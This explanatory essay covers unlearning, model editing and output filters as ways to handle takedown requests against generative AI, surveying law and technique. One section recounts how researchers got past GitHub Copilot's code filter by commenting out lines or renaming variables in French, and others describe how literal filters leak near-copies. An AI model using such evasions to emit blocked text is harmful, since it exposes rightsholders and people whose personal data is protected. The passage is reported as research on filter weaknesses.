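# Unlearning and Model Editing as a Takedown Remedy for Generative AI

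## What it means to ask a model to take something down

Generative AI models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, sometimes reproduce material from their training data, such as a lyric, a news article or a private phone number. People whose work, face or personal details appear in the output have started asking providers, the companies that train the models or run them for users, to make it stop. The familiar procedure on the web is for a host to receive a notice and take the page down, usually without a court order. That procedure is harder to apply to a trained model, because providers can stop the output in several ways that have quite different effects.

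Suppose a songwriter types the title of a song into a chatbot and gets back the whole 300-word lyric. The songwriter writes to the provider and asks that the chatbot never do this again.

If a lyric is on a fan's web page, the host can comply with a takedown request by deleting the file. The uploader can object if the complaint is wrong, and anyone can visit the page's address to check that the copy is gone. Inside a model, the lyric has no address to check and no uploader to object. A chatbot's refusal to print the lyric doesn't show that it has been removed, since the chatbot may print it later for someone who words the request differently.

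Music publishers are already fighting over this in court. In comments cited in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), Universal Music Group described the lawsuit that it and other publishers brought against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The publishers listed 500 instances in which simply asking for a popular song's lyrics produced a nearly identical copy. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that in late October 2026 a California judge called Anthropic's arguments for fair use, the American defence for some unlicensed copying, "slippery". Days later, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*, a judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend those claims.

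### Where the lyric is

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code for combining them. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. Training software feeds in a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this across millions or billions of works. To produce text, a system runs the trained model repeatedly, picking one probable token at a time. The Copyright Office borrows an example from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, in which a model given "Twinkle twinkle" will most likely continue with "little star" because those words are the most likely to come next in text people have written.

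This procedure does not separate learning how lyrics generally go from learning a particular lyric, because the same small adjustments can produce either. In the second case, called memorisation, the weights store a piece of training data that the model can reproduce exactly or nearly. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, stresses that memorisation, a property of the model, is distinct from extraction, which means prompting the model to output the memorised text.

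If a chatbot recites a whole lyric from its title alone, with no help from the web, its weights hold the words in some form, because a run of lucky guesses that long is too unlikely. A 300-word lyric is about 400 tokens. If the system picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and the correct next token always has probability p, the full lyric comes out word for word with probability p⁴⁰⁰. That is about 5 chances in 10 billion billion at p = 0.9, about 2% at p = 0.99, and about 67% at p = 0.999, so random sampling reproduces the lyric reliably only when p is very close to 1. Many systems favour the top-ranked token, and one that always picks it will recite the lyric whenever the correct token ranks first at every step.

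What form is a much harder question. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, point out that with an ordinary text file one can show which 1s and 0s make up the file, and that for a work inside a model one generally can't. The companies aren't hiding the location. They mostly don't know it either. (Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI companies in some of the copyright cases, though this particular point is an awkward one for both sides.)

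Memorisation is also very uneven. When Cooper, Lemley and other researchers gave Meta's downloadable model Llama 3.1 70B a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book. The same procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, produced a plausible pastiche with no long passage matching the book. That doesn't prove the model memorised none of *Sandman Slim*, because another prompt might have worked. Memorisation is more likely when a text is duplicated in the training data, when the model is larger, and when the passage is unusual. A hit song whose words appear on hundreds of fan sites is therefore much more likely to be memorised than an obscure album track.

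The songwriter also needs to be careful with evidence. Cooper gives the usual minimum for a valid extraction claim as 50 tokens, about 37 words, since shorter matches may be coincidence. A full lyric is about eight times that long, but reproducing it isn't evidence of extraction if the words were in the prompt. A chatbot that receives "Repeat after me" followed by the first line of *Harry Potter* will repeat the line whether or not it trained on the book.

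### The model and the system around it

The songwriter used a chatbot, which is a system made up of a model and the software that prepares the user's prompt, adds hidden instructions, connects search engines and other tools, and checks the answer before the user sees it. Any part of this software can change what the user sees without changing the model's weights. Lemley and Cooper note that a model may have memorised a text that the product built on it never shows to users. But when a company publishes a model's weights, as Meta does with Llama, it doesn't have to include the protective software, and whoever downloads the model decides what software to use with it.

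Many chatbots look things up, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This causes a separate problem because the answer draws on text that may never have been in the training data. In the Copyright Office's example, a user asks Claude which show won the drama prize at the 2024 Emmys. Claude generates a search query, an outside search engine runs it, and the system adds the full text of the top results to the prompt.

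Now suppose the provider does everything the songwriter asks and trains a new model on data that excludes the lyric. A user asks for the song. The system searches the web, finds the fan page and pastes the words into the prompt, and the model copies them out, just as it would after "Repeat after me". Changing the weights could prevent this only by wrecking the model's general ability to work with text in a prompt, which it also needs to summarise a contract or correct an essay.

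Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the general argument in *UnUnlearning* (2024). They imagine a model that has perfectly lost the concept of a tiger. It still has "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs some of those for zebras and much else, so it can reason about tigers again once a user describes one in those terms. They conclude that providers will need filters even after flawless unlearning. Their concern was dangerous knowledge such as bomb-making, and they explicitly leave privacy requests aside. The lyric is, if anything, an easier case for their argument, because the model only has to copy, not reason.

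A roughly similar dispute has reached the European Union's top court. According to Courthouse News, the Hungarian publisher Like Company says that answers from Google's chatbot Gemini reproduced parts of its news articles without permission or payment. To the extent that such text comes from a live search, changing the model's weights would not remove it. The provider would have to block the output or keep the page out of the system's searches. In the songwriter's case, the ordinary takedown procedure also still works on the fan page, because the page has an address and an uploader.

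### What has to disappear

The songwriter wants a particular string of words removed, which is about the easiest target to describe. A computer can compare an output with the original and search the training data for the same string. Even this target has unclear boundaries, since a version with altered punctuation and two changed words is still recognisably the lyric. Other requesters (people or companies asking for removal, whether or not they have a valid claim) want things removed that are harder to define.

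An illustrator may object to a character or a style, which a provider can't find by searching for a string. Infringement doesn't require matching text either. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of infringement under EU law, notes that similar narrative structure, character dynamics or stylistic choices can infringe without any literal overlap. It is hard to decide which training data are responsible for such similarities. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) uses Spiderman as an example. A provider could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman it finds and still leave in photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes. If it instead deleted everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, the model would also lose a great deal that no one had complained about.

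A person who asks for their face to be removed from a model may also appear in other people's pictures. Someone has to decide whether the request covers only portraits of the requester, or also family photographs and crowd scenes with the requester in the background. Someone then has to find those images among millions, probably with recognition software that makes mistakes.

Personal facts raise a different problem, because a model can produce facts it never stored. Deleting every document that contains a certain phone number doesn't stop a model from generating that number, since it has learned what phone numbers look like. Cooper and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a user supplies someone's address and demographic details and the model infers that person's health status from patterns in data about similar people. The model can do this even if its training set contains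 none of that person's data.

False statements are the extreme case because there may be nothing to delete. A chatbot might tell users that an honest accountant went to prison for fraud when no document anywhere says so. The accountant may also prefer that the chatbot give correct information rather than say nothing.

### Four remedies, two goals

A provider that wants to act on a request has four broad choices. One is an output filter, a check outside the model that blocks or changes an answer before the user sees it. The filter does not change the model's weights.

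Fine-tuning trains the existing model a little further, for instance on examples that answer requests for the lyric with a polite refusal. Model editing makes a small, calculated change to selected weights to alter one fact or association. Both change the model itself, at a tiny fraction of the cost of building a new one.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on a given lyric. The name covers methods ranging from those with mathematical guarantees to those that only make the lyric less likely to appear.

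Retraining means discarding the model and training a new one on data without the lyric. Researchers often call it the gold standard, but it is often too expensive for today's largest models.

Cooper and colleagues, a group of three dozen computer scientists, lawyers and policy specialists, sort these choices by aim into removal and suppression. Removal ends the influence of specific training data on the model's weights. Suppression makes specific outputs rarer or blocks them, regardless of what the weights still hold. Retraining is a form of removal, while filters, fine-tuning and editing are forms of suppression. The term "unlearning" is confusing because it originally meant removal, but most generative AI methods now called unlearning only suppress outputs.

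Suppose a round of fine-tuning lowers the probability of each correct token in a lyric from 0.999 to 0.99. The chance of getting the full lyric on any one try drops from about 67% to about 2%, so a tester who tries five times will probably report success. But someone who tries a hundred times has about an 84% chance of seeing the full lyric at least once.

Cooper and colleagues use this distinction to derive five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. Suppression can't replace removal. If a law or a court requires that the lyric's influence be removed from the weights, a chatbot that merely withholds the words doesn't comply. Removal also doesn't guarantee suppression, because other pages may quote the chorus, and an image model trained without any unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse can still draw something very like him.

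The next two mismatches concern what anyone can conclude from a model's outputs. First, researchers usually judge unlearning by prompting the model and reading its answers, which tests the answers rather than the model itself. Second, people can use the same answer for different purposes. A user might want the lyric for a parody or a review, which the law may well allow, and no adjustment to the weights can distinguish that user from someone pirating the song. The last mismatch is collateral damage. Removing one thing tends to disturb others, often unpredictably, so a model might get worse at reproducing other songs from the same album.

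The paper argues from how training works and gives examples, but it doesn't measure how often each failure occurs. Many of the people who signed it worked at Google or Microsoft, which would receive removal requests and have reason to want modest expectations. But the argument doesn't depend on their motives, and it also weakens the companies' position, because they can't claim that a model no longer contains the lyric just because it no longer recites it. The paper's practical advice is softer than its title. It recommends that courts and regulators decide, for each area of law, whether they want removal or suppression, and then ask whether the provider made reasonable efforts.

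### Four questions that divide people

How much the songwriter can fairly demand depends partly on whether a model that has memorised a lyric is itself a copy of the lyric. If it is, making and distributing the model may infringe even if nobody ever asks for the song, and filtering the output doesn't change that. If it isn't, only the outputs matter, and a good filter may be enough. A German court and an English one have reached opposite conclusions on this question.

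People also disagree about whether unlearning removes content from a model or only hides it. A provider may believe a lyric is gone because no test prompt reproduces it, even though the model still contains it.

A takedown is also hard for the requester to verify. The songwriter sees only a chat window, while the provider has the weights, the training data and the filter settings, and may regard all of them as trade secrets. Failing to extract the lyric proves little, as the *Sandman Slim* example showed, so a requester without inside access is asked to take the provider's word.

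Some requests will also be dishonest or mistaken. A politician might claim that a true report is false, and a company might claim a rival's text as its own. On the web, an uploader can at least notice that a page has disappeared and object. A change to a model affects every user at once, and most would never learn that anything was missing.

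## Who can demand removal today, and from whom

Most of the rules that let someone demand removal today apply to companies that host what other people upload, so the web's takedown law doesn't fit the songwriter's case. A few rules apply to the company that trained the model, but they are much vaguer about what the company has to do.

### Copyright notices

In the United States, the familiar takedown procedure comes from section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. A site that stores material for its users doesn't have to pay damages for their copyright infringements if it promptly removes the material after a proper notice and meets a few other conditions. A site that ignores the notice doesn't violate section 512, but it loses that protection, and the copyright owner can sue it under ordinary copyright law.

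The notice has to name the work, point to the infringing material precisely enough for the site to find it, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender swears under penalty of perjury only that they may act for the copyright owner, whereas an uploader who objects must swear, under the same penalty, to a good-faith belief that the site removed the material by mistake. The uploader must also accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The site then puts the material back after 10 to 14 business days unless the sender sues. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement in a notice owes damages, including legal fees, to the people it hurts, but a sender who was merely careless does not.

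The section 512 notice procedure mostly fails against a chatbot that reproduces a song lyric. The protection for hosts covers infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user", but the provider put the lyric in the model through training, and its system composes the answer. The provider therefore probably has no section 512 protection to lose by ignoring a notice. The procedure also assumes that the material has an address and an uploader, and a lyric in a model has neither.

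A letter may still be worth sending, because a company that carries on after a warning will find it harder to deny that it infringed wilfully. For registered works, American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, compared with the usual maximum of $30,000. But the sender would still be bringing an ordinary copyright claim, and the provider could raise any of the usual defences, including fair use.

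Section 512 does fit one part of the AI business, sites such as Hugging Face where people upload trained models for others to download, because each model there has an address and an uploader. If the weights of a model that memorised a lyric count as a copy of that lyric, a notice could in principle remove the whole model from the site over one song. A German court held that such weights are a copy in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA, but an English court declined to treat weights as a copy in Getty Images' case.

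### Intimate images

American law is much stricter about intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced its removal rules since 19 May 2026. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any known identical copies. According to the FTC's guide for businesses, the rules cover AI-made "digital forgeries" as well as real photographs, and each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

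According to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, a removal request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of good faith and contact details. The Act has no counter-notice process. Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained* adds that a platform is generally not liable to the person who posted an image if it removes the image in the reasonable belief that the Act covers it. A platform with 48 hours to deal with a doubtful request therefore has little reason to refuse it.

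The Act applies to services open to the public that mainly provide a forum for users' content, and to those that publish or host nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of business. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, think the test applies to each service rather than to the company as a whole. On that reading, an AI company's public gallery of users' pictures would probably fall under the Act. The image generator behind it is less clearly covered if it shows each picture only to the user who asked for it.

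On 20 May 2026, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen companies. Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance* (2026) identifies the targets as AI "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In its template for the letters, the FTC (2026) objects that people have no way to request the removal of intimate images "appearing on the platform", but it doesn't tell the companies to change the models that make the images.

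The FTC suggests that platforms find copies of a reported picture by hashing, in which software computes a short code from each file and identical files get the same code. Orrick also mentions perceptual hashing, which can catch a copy that someone has cropped or recoloured. Removing copies still leaves a serious gap for the person in the picture, because a generator can make a new picture of them in a different pose every few seconds. None of these is a copy of the picture in the first request, so the victim has to find and report each one.

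An amendment to the EU's AI Act bans nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It doesn't depend on a victim finding each image and complaining, but it provides no removal procedure, and someone who wants a general-purpose image model to stop generating clothed images of them can't use it.

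### Imitated faces and voices

American performers have been lobbying for the NO FAKES Act, which would cover images of clothed people as well as voices. It would give every individual a federal property right in digital replicas of their voice and likeness, meaning highly realistic computer-generated imitations. Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), so for now nobody can use it to demand removal.

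Under the committee's version of the bill, printed in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a site for user uploads would have to remove a replica after a notice, along with later uploads that match its digital fingerprint. The bill also allows a counter-notice, which earlier drafts lacked and which follows the DMCA's, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). It would require a physical signature in front of a notary, which is a lot to ask of someone defending a short parody. A sender would owe at least $25,000 for each false notice, and one who failed to consider in good faith whether the replica was lawful would count as having lied knowingly. This would make careless senders liable, which section 512 does not.

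The bill exposes the companies that make the tools to little liability. A product or service would be illegal only if its maker designed it mainly to produce unauthorised replicas of a "specifically identified individual", if it had little other commercial use, or if someone marketed it for that purpose. A separate clause protects the makers of all other tools from liability for the replicas that people publish with them. The maker of a general image generator would almost certainly not be liable just because it can draw a famous actor. Even the maker of a voice-cloning app might argue that the app imitates any voice a user uploads and so targets nobody in particular. The actor could get the resulting videos removed from video sites one by one, but couldn't use the bill to make the provider of a general model change it.

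The committee also added a defence for a resemblance that is "purely coincidental", available only if the person isn't publicly known or their likeness has no commercial value. An image model may well generate a face that happens to resemble a real person's, but it is less clear whether the resemblance counts as coincidental if that person's photographs were in the training data.

### Personal data and false statements

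European data protection law applies more directly to model providers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, whether or not it hosts anything for users. Article 17 lets people require such an organisation to erase their data "without undue delay" on several grounds, such as when they have withdrawn consent or the use was unlawful. The organisation can refuse where it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, among other exceptions. It has one month to tell the person what it has done, or up to three in complex cases. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

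Erasing personal data from a chat log or training file is familiar work, but it is less clear whether a model's weights contain personal data at all. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store none, so people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view that December in its Opinion 28/2024. It would treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of getting those data out is insignificant, whether through deliberate extraction or in answer to an ordinary question. Regulators have to decide this case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

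The Board's test concerns what people can extract from the model, so it doesn't obviously require removal in the strict sense. A provider could argue that it has made a phone number so hard to extract that the number no longer counts as personal data in the model. That argument is stronger for a chatbot behind a company's servers than for published weights, which anyone can attack for as long as they like. Under the Opinion, if a company trained a model on unlawfully processed data, a regulator may order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible and the order would be proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. The FTC has imposed similar deletion orders in the United States. The Board also lists voluntary safeguards that can help a provider justify its training, including a channel for people to report that a model has reproduced their data, so that the provider can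 consider unlearning.

People have also used data protection law against false statements. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking all other information about the person.

In March 2025 noyb took a far worse case to the Norwegian regulator. A man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he was serving 21 years for murdering two of his sons. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. Noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model, and asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete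 the defamatory output and fine-tune the model. The combination is odd, since fine-tuning suppresses information rather than deleting it, but it was perhaps the most that a complainant outside OpenAI could specify.

The other route for someone in Holmen's position is a defamation suit, and courts have differed on whether a provider is liable for its chatbot's falsehoods. In May 2025 a court in Georgia dismissed the radio host Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's invented claim that he had embezzled money, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the claim as fact. In September 2025 the Hamburg regional court treated a false statement by xAI's chatbot Grok, that the campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money, as xAI's own and issued an injunction against the company. An injunction like this forbids a statement and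 leaves the company to work out how to stop its model from producing it.

### The European code for model providers

The closest thing to a takedown desk for models is the complaint contact required by the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and they can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they have one. By February 2026 the Code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the newsletter issue *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, so a novelist worried that their book could be extracted from Llama, as with *Harry Potter*, would have had no contact under the Code for a complaint.

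Measure 1.4 of the copyright chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Peukert and Castets-Renard, commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from generating outputs that reproduce protected training content "in an infringing manner". Signatories also commit to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service. Providers of open-source models owe the same technical safeguards, but only have to warn users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited.

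Under Measure 1.5, each signatory names a contact point and lets copyright holders, or bodies such as music collecting societies, submit "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated complaints" electronically. The signatory must act on them "in a diligent, non-arbitrary manner and within a reasonable time", unless they are "manifestly unfounded" or repeat a complaint it has already answered from the same rightsholder. A songwriter whose lyric reappears after a model update would do well to send new evidence, so that the provider can't treat the second complaint as a repeat.

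This is much less than a takedown right. The complaint has to allege that the signatory broke its commitments under the chapter, not that it infringed a particular song. So the songwriter would have to argue that a chatbot reciting 300 words when given only a title shows that the safeguards weren't appropriate. That argument seems strong, but the provider judges it first. The Code has no fixed deadline, no sworn statement, no penalty for false complaints and no counter-notice for anyone who wanted the output. The "manifestly unfounded" test also does little to stop dishonest requesters, because a false claim of ownership can be plausible. The complaints desk handles only copyright, so neither Holmen nor the actor whose face was copied could use it.

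The drafters considered asking for more. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for users' rights in copyright, took part in the consultation. Its *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how the output measure changed between drafts. The first draft put duties on the finished system, which COMMUNIA opposed because they would in effect have required output filters and put lawful uses such as quotation at risk. The second targeted models whose outputs were too similar to protected works. The third replaced similarity with memorisation in the model itself, a change COMMUNIA welcomed. The final version dropped memorisation too, and the chair explained that it is a technical term with no legal definition.

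That reason is true but not very satisfying, since the drafters could have written a definition, starting with an extraction test with a minimum length, like Cooper's 50 tokens. The measure they adopted, Measure 1.4, can be read in two ways. Its safeguards must prevent "models" from generating infringing outputs, and an output filter acts only after the model has generated the words, so a strict reader could conclude that a filter isn't enough. But the measure's stated purpose is to reduce the risk that a downstream AI system, the product built on the model, produces infringing output, and a filter does that. Providers will presumably prefer the second reading.

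Signing the Code doesn't settle the copyright question either, because the Code expressly leaves it to the courts. A provider could honour every commitment in its copyright chapter and still lose an infringement case. The EU's AI Office, which supervises all providers of general-purpose models whether or not they signed, gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

### Which technical measure is enough

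Suppose the songwriter complains to a signatory, which adds the lyric to a blocklist within a week and closes the complaint. The Code doesn't settle whether that is enough. "Proportionate" depends partly on the provider's size, so a start-up and Google might owe the same songwriter different safeguards. The GDPR is no more specific, because it doesn't define erasure for any kind of storage, including model weights. The Board's Opinion mentions unlearning but doesn't name a method or a test that a provider would have to pass.

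Regulators know how developers handle removal requests in practice. In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, brought data protection regulators from several countries together with academic specialists in unlearning. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) reports that the specialists agreed developers weren't routinely using retraining or approximate unlearning to meet requests. Most relied on filters. One idea was to collect requests and handle them together at the next scheduled retraining, but the specialists doubted that companies would do it. This would also be hard to reconcile with Article 17, because a person entitled to an answer within one month, or at most three, might wait much longer for the next model.

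In March 2026, the European Parliament asked for stronger measures against infringing outputs. In its reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission promised to study how technology can help "prevent, detect and remove" infringing content without affecting lawful uses. It said the results would inform the Code's copyright measures, but it had not yet launched the study. In the meantime, the provider chooses the measure, and a requester who thinks it too weak has to persuade a regulator or a judge afterwards.

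## The case for filtering what the system outputs

A provider that adds the songwriter's lyric to a blocklist does not change the model's weights. The argument that this is enough is that a takedown has never meant erasing every copy. When a video site takes down a clip, the uploader and everyone who downloaded it still have the file. Section 512 calls only for the site to remove the material "or disable access to" it. On this view, the songwriter's complaint is that strangers can read the lyric in a chat window, so the remedy should keep the lyric from appearing there.

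Filtering also has practical advantages over any change to the weights. A provider can add an entry to the filter within hours and delete it just as fast if the complaint turns out to be false. The entry doesn't affect the model's other abilities. The same entry can cover every model the company runs, including future ones, whereas a provider that changes weights has to start again with each new model. Filtering also catches a lyric the system has just fetched from a fan page, which even perfect unlearning would not block.

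### The search engine precedent

European law already accepts something similar from search engines. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case against Google, that people can ask a search engine to drop certain links from the results for their name. The linked pages stay online, and other searches can still find them. Lawyers call this delisting, or de-referencing.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, then insisted that Google delist worldwide. Google refused, and the Court of Justice of the European Union mostly sided with it. The *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019) requires a search engine to delist on its versions for all the member states and to discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through its other versions, but EU law doesn't require it to delist everywhere. The Court interpreted several provisions, including Article 17 of the GDPR, the same right to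 erasure that someone would use against a chatbot. So a company can sometimes satisfy the right to erasure by removing links from certain search results in certain countries.

This is only an analogy, because the Court was asked where Google had to delist, not whether hiding something is as good as deleting it. A search engine also links to pages that other people published and may have every right to keep up, whereas a chatbot provider trained the model itself and its system composes the answer. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, could fairly argue that removing that story from OpenAI's weights would not restrict any newspaper's freedom.

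The geographical part of the ruling applies better to generative AI. A song may be out of copyright in one country and protected in another, and a filter can block it only for users where it is protected. A company that runs one model for the whole world can't vary the model's weights by country.

### Matching words

The simplest text filter checks a finished answer against a list. Software strips out capitals, punctuation and extra spaces. It then takes words 1 to 10 of the answer, words 2 to 11 and so on, and looks up each run in a table of runs from protected texts. If it finds a match, it withholds the answer or makes the model try again. (OpenAI has blocked a few people's names in ChatGPT in a similarly blunt way.)

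Regenerating a blocked output works badly for the texts that matter most. A system that always picks the top-ranked token will produce the same lyric on every attempt, so the filter blocks each one and the user gets nothing. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes MemFree decoding, a filter that works while the model is writing. Before the system adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a blocked sequence. If it would, the filter sets the token's probability to zero, and the system chooses among the others.

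A filter could protect the invented lyric "The ferry left at seven with my brother's yellow coat" by blocking every run of four words from it. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. The model has written "The ferry left" and gives "at" a probability of 97%, "around" 2% and all other words a combined 1%. The filter rules out "at" because it would complete the blocked run "the ferry left at". Rescaling the remaining probabilities to total 100% raises "around" to about 67%, and the system picks it.

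The filter then allows "seven", because "ferry left around seven" isn't in the original, and it allows "with" and "my" for the same reason. It blocks "brother's", because "seven with my brother's" is in the original, so the system picks "father's" instead. The filter also allows "yellow" and "coat", and the user reads "The ferry left around seven with my father's yellow coat".

The filter ensures that the line repeats no run of four words from the original, but eight of the ten words are still in place, and any songwriter would recognise it. A filter that blocks only longer runs lets more of the original through. Ippolito and colleagues used runs of ten tokens in their experiments. At that length, the model has to change only every tenth token, so a 400-token lyric could come out with 360 tokens intact.

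They tested the filter on GPT-Neo, a family of small models with public training data. They gave each model 50 tokens from a passage it had trained on and compared its next 50 with the original, using a standard score for overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. Without the filter, larger models scored higher. With it, the score stayed around 0.6 at every size, below the 0.75 that the researchers treated as a near-copy. So MemFree helped a good deal on average, and they found no damage to the model's performance on other tasks. But some answers were still close copies, many of them lists of numbers. (A later benchmark, CoTaEval, compared MemFree with unlearning and other takedown methods.)

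### Keeping a record of what to block

A text filter can work largely without keeping a copy of the text it blocks. MemFree does this with a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each blocked sequence, a formula picks several positions in the row and the software sets them to 1. To check a new sequence, the software applies the same formula and looks at the positions it picks. If any of them is 0, the sequence isn't on the list. If all are 1, it almost certainly is, though other entries may have set those bits by chance. The filter therefore never misses a listed sequence but occasionally blocks one that isn't listed.

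The row of bits contains no readable lyrics and is small compared with the training set. For a training set of about 800 gigabytes, Ippolito and colleagues needed 1.6 gigabytes to cover the repeated sequences, which a model is most likely to memorise, and 40.5 gigabytes to cover every run of ten tokens.

The filter doesn't keep its contents perfectly secret, though. Someone who obtained it and knew the first nine words of a blocked run could test candidates for the tenth. Short personal details are much easier to guess, because a computer can try all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers. A provider that blocks phone numbers would therefore need to mix a secret key into the formula and guard that key. Still, companies that send marketing emails already keep lists of people who asked them to stop, so that they don't email them again.

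### The Copilot filter

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant trained on public code, has used a text filter commercially for more than four years. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), developers have been able since June 2022 to block suggestions that match 150 or more characters of public code, ignoring spaces.

Ippolito and colleagues soon got around Copilot's filter. They asked Copilot for a famous function from the video game Quake III that computes an inverse square root unusually fast. The filter blocked the ordinary request. When they started each line of the prompt with "#", which marks a comment in Python, Copilot produced the whole function with a "#" on every line. When they translated some of the variable names into French, it produced the function with French names. Copilot's output also passed the filter without any trick in the prompt when it changed a capital letter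 or made a small mistake in memorised text.

Copilot has changed models since those tests, but the weakness was in literal matching, and a more capable model is better at following a request to translate or restyle code it has memorized. GitHub's current documentation still describes much the same comparison. The software takes each suggestion, plus roughly 150 characters of the code around it, and looks for the same text in an index of GitHub's public repositories. The index is refreshed every few months, so the filter can miss matches to very new code. Matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. Customers can have matching suggestions discarded, or accept them with a link to the original and its licence, although GitHub notes that some Copilot products can't block them.

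Linking to the source is a useful option between showing the matching text and blocking it. Much public code is free to copy if the user credits its author, and a link may serve those authors better than blocking the output. It would not help someone whose home address is the matching text.

A minimum match length of 150 characters wouldn't suit every request either. That is roughly 25 English words, so a short chorus could get through the filter, and a phone number always would. Lowering the minimum to ten characters for all text would block many ordinary phrases. The provider therefore has to set different minimums for different kinds of material, which means deciding what kind each requester wants blocked.

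To catch paraphrases and translations, a provider can use a second model to check whether an answer is too close in meaning to a protected text. This would probably block a French translation of a lyric. It would also block some summaries and parodies, and each check would in effect be a decision about copyright. Ippolito and colleagues expected a cat-and-mouse game, because nobody can list in advance every style in which a model might restate a text.

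How much the leaks matter depends on who requested the takedown. Most people who want a song's lyrics ask for them directly, so a filter that blocks those prompts protects most of the songwriter's market even if a few determined users get through. But a woman hiding from a violent former partner is still in danger if he is the one determined user who gets through.

### Pictures, faces and instructions

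Image filters can compare fingerprints made by perceptual hashing. One simple method shrinks a picture to nine grey pixels across and eight down, then records whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbour on the right. The eight comparisons in each of the eight rows give a fingerprint of 64 ones and zeros. Resizing or recompressing the picture flips only a few of them. The software can therefore treat two pictures as the same if, say, ten or fewer differ, although heavy cropping can defeat this method.

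People can use a fingerprint-matching system without handing over their intimate photographs. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, has them compute the fingerprint on their own phone or computer and send only that. Since fingerprints can't catch newly generated pictures, the check may be more useful on the photographs that users upload for editing. If a woman has registered a holiday photograph of herself, an image editor can block it when a former boyfriend uploads it, though he can still use one she hasn't registered.

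To block a character or a person in any pose, the provider needs a classifier, a model trained to estimate how likely it is that a picture contains, for example, Spider-Man. The provider then blocks every picture that scores above a chosen threshold. If a service makes ten million pictures a day and the classifier wrongly flags one lawful picture in a thousand, the service will block about 10,000 lawful pictures a day for that one character. Raising the threshold reduces that number but lets through more pictures that do contain Spider-Man.

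Face recognition works by turning each face into a list of numbers and measuring how far it is from the lists on file, so it will sometimes block a lookalike. It also makes the record-keeping problem most awkward, because a person who doesn't want the system to generate their face has to register it first. The service then has to scan the faces in everyone else's pictures for a match, and the GDPR restricts the use of biometric data to identify people.

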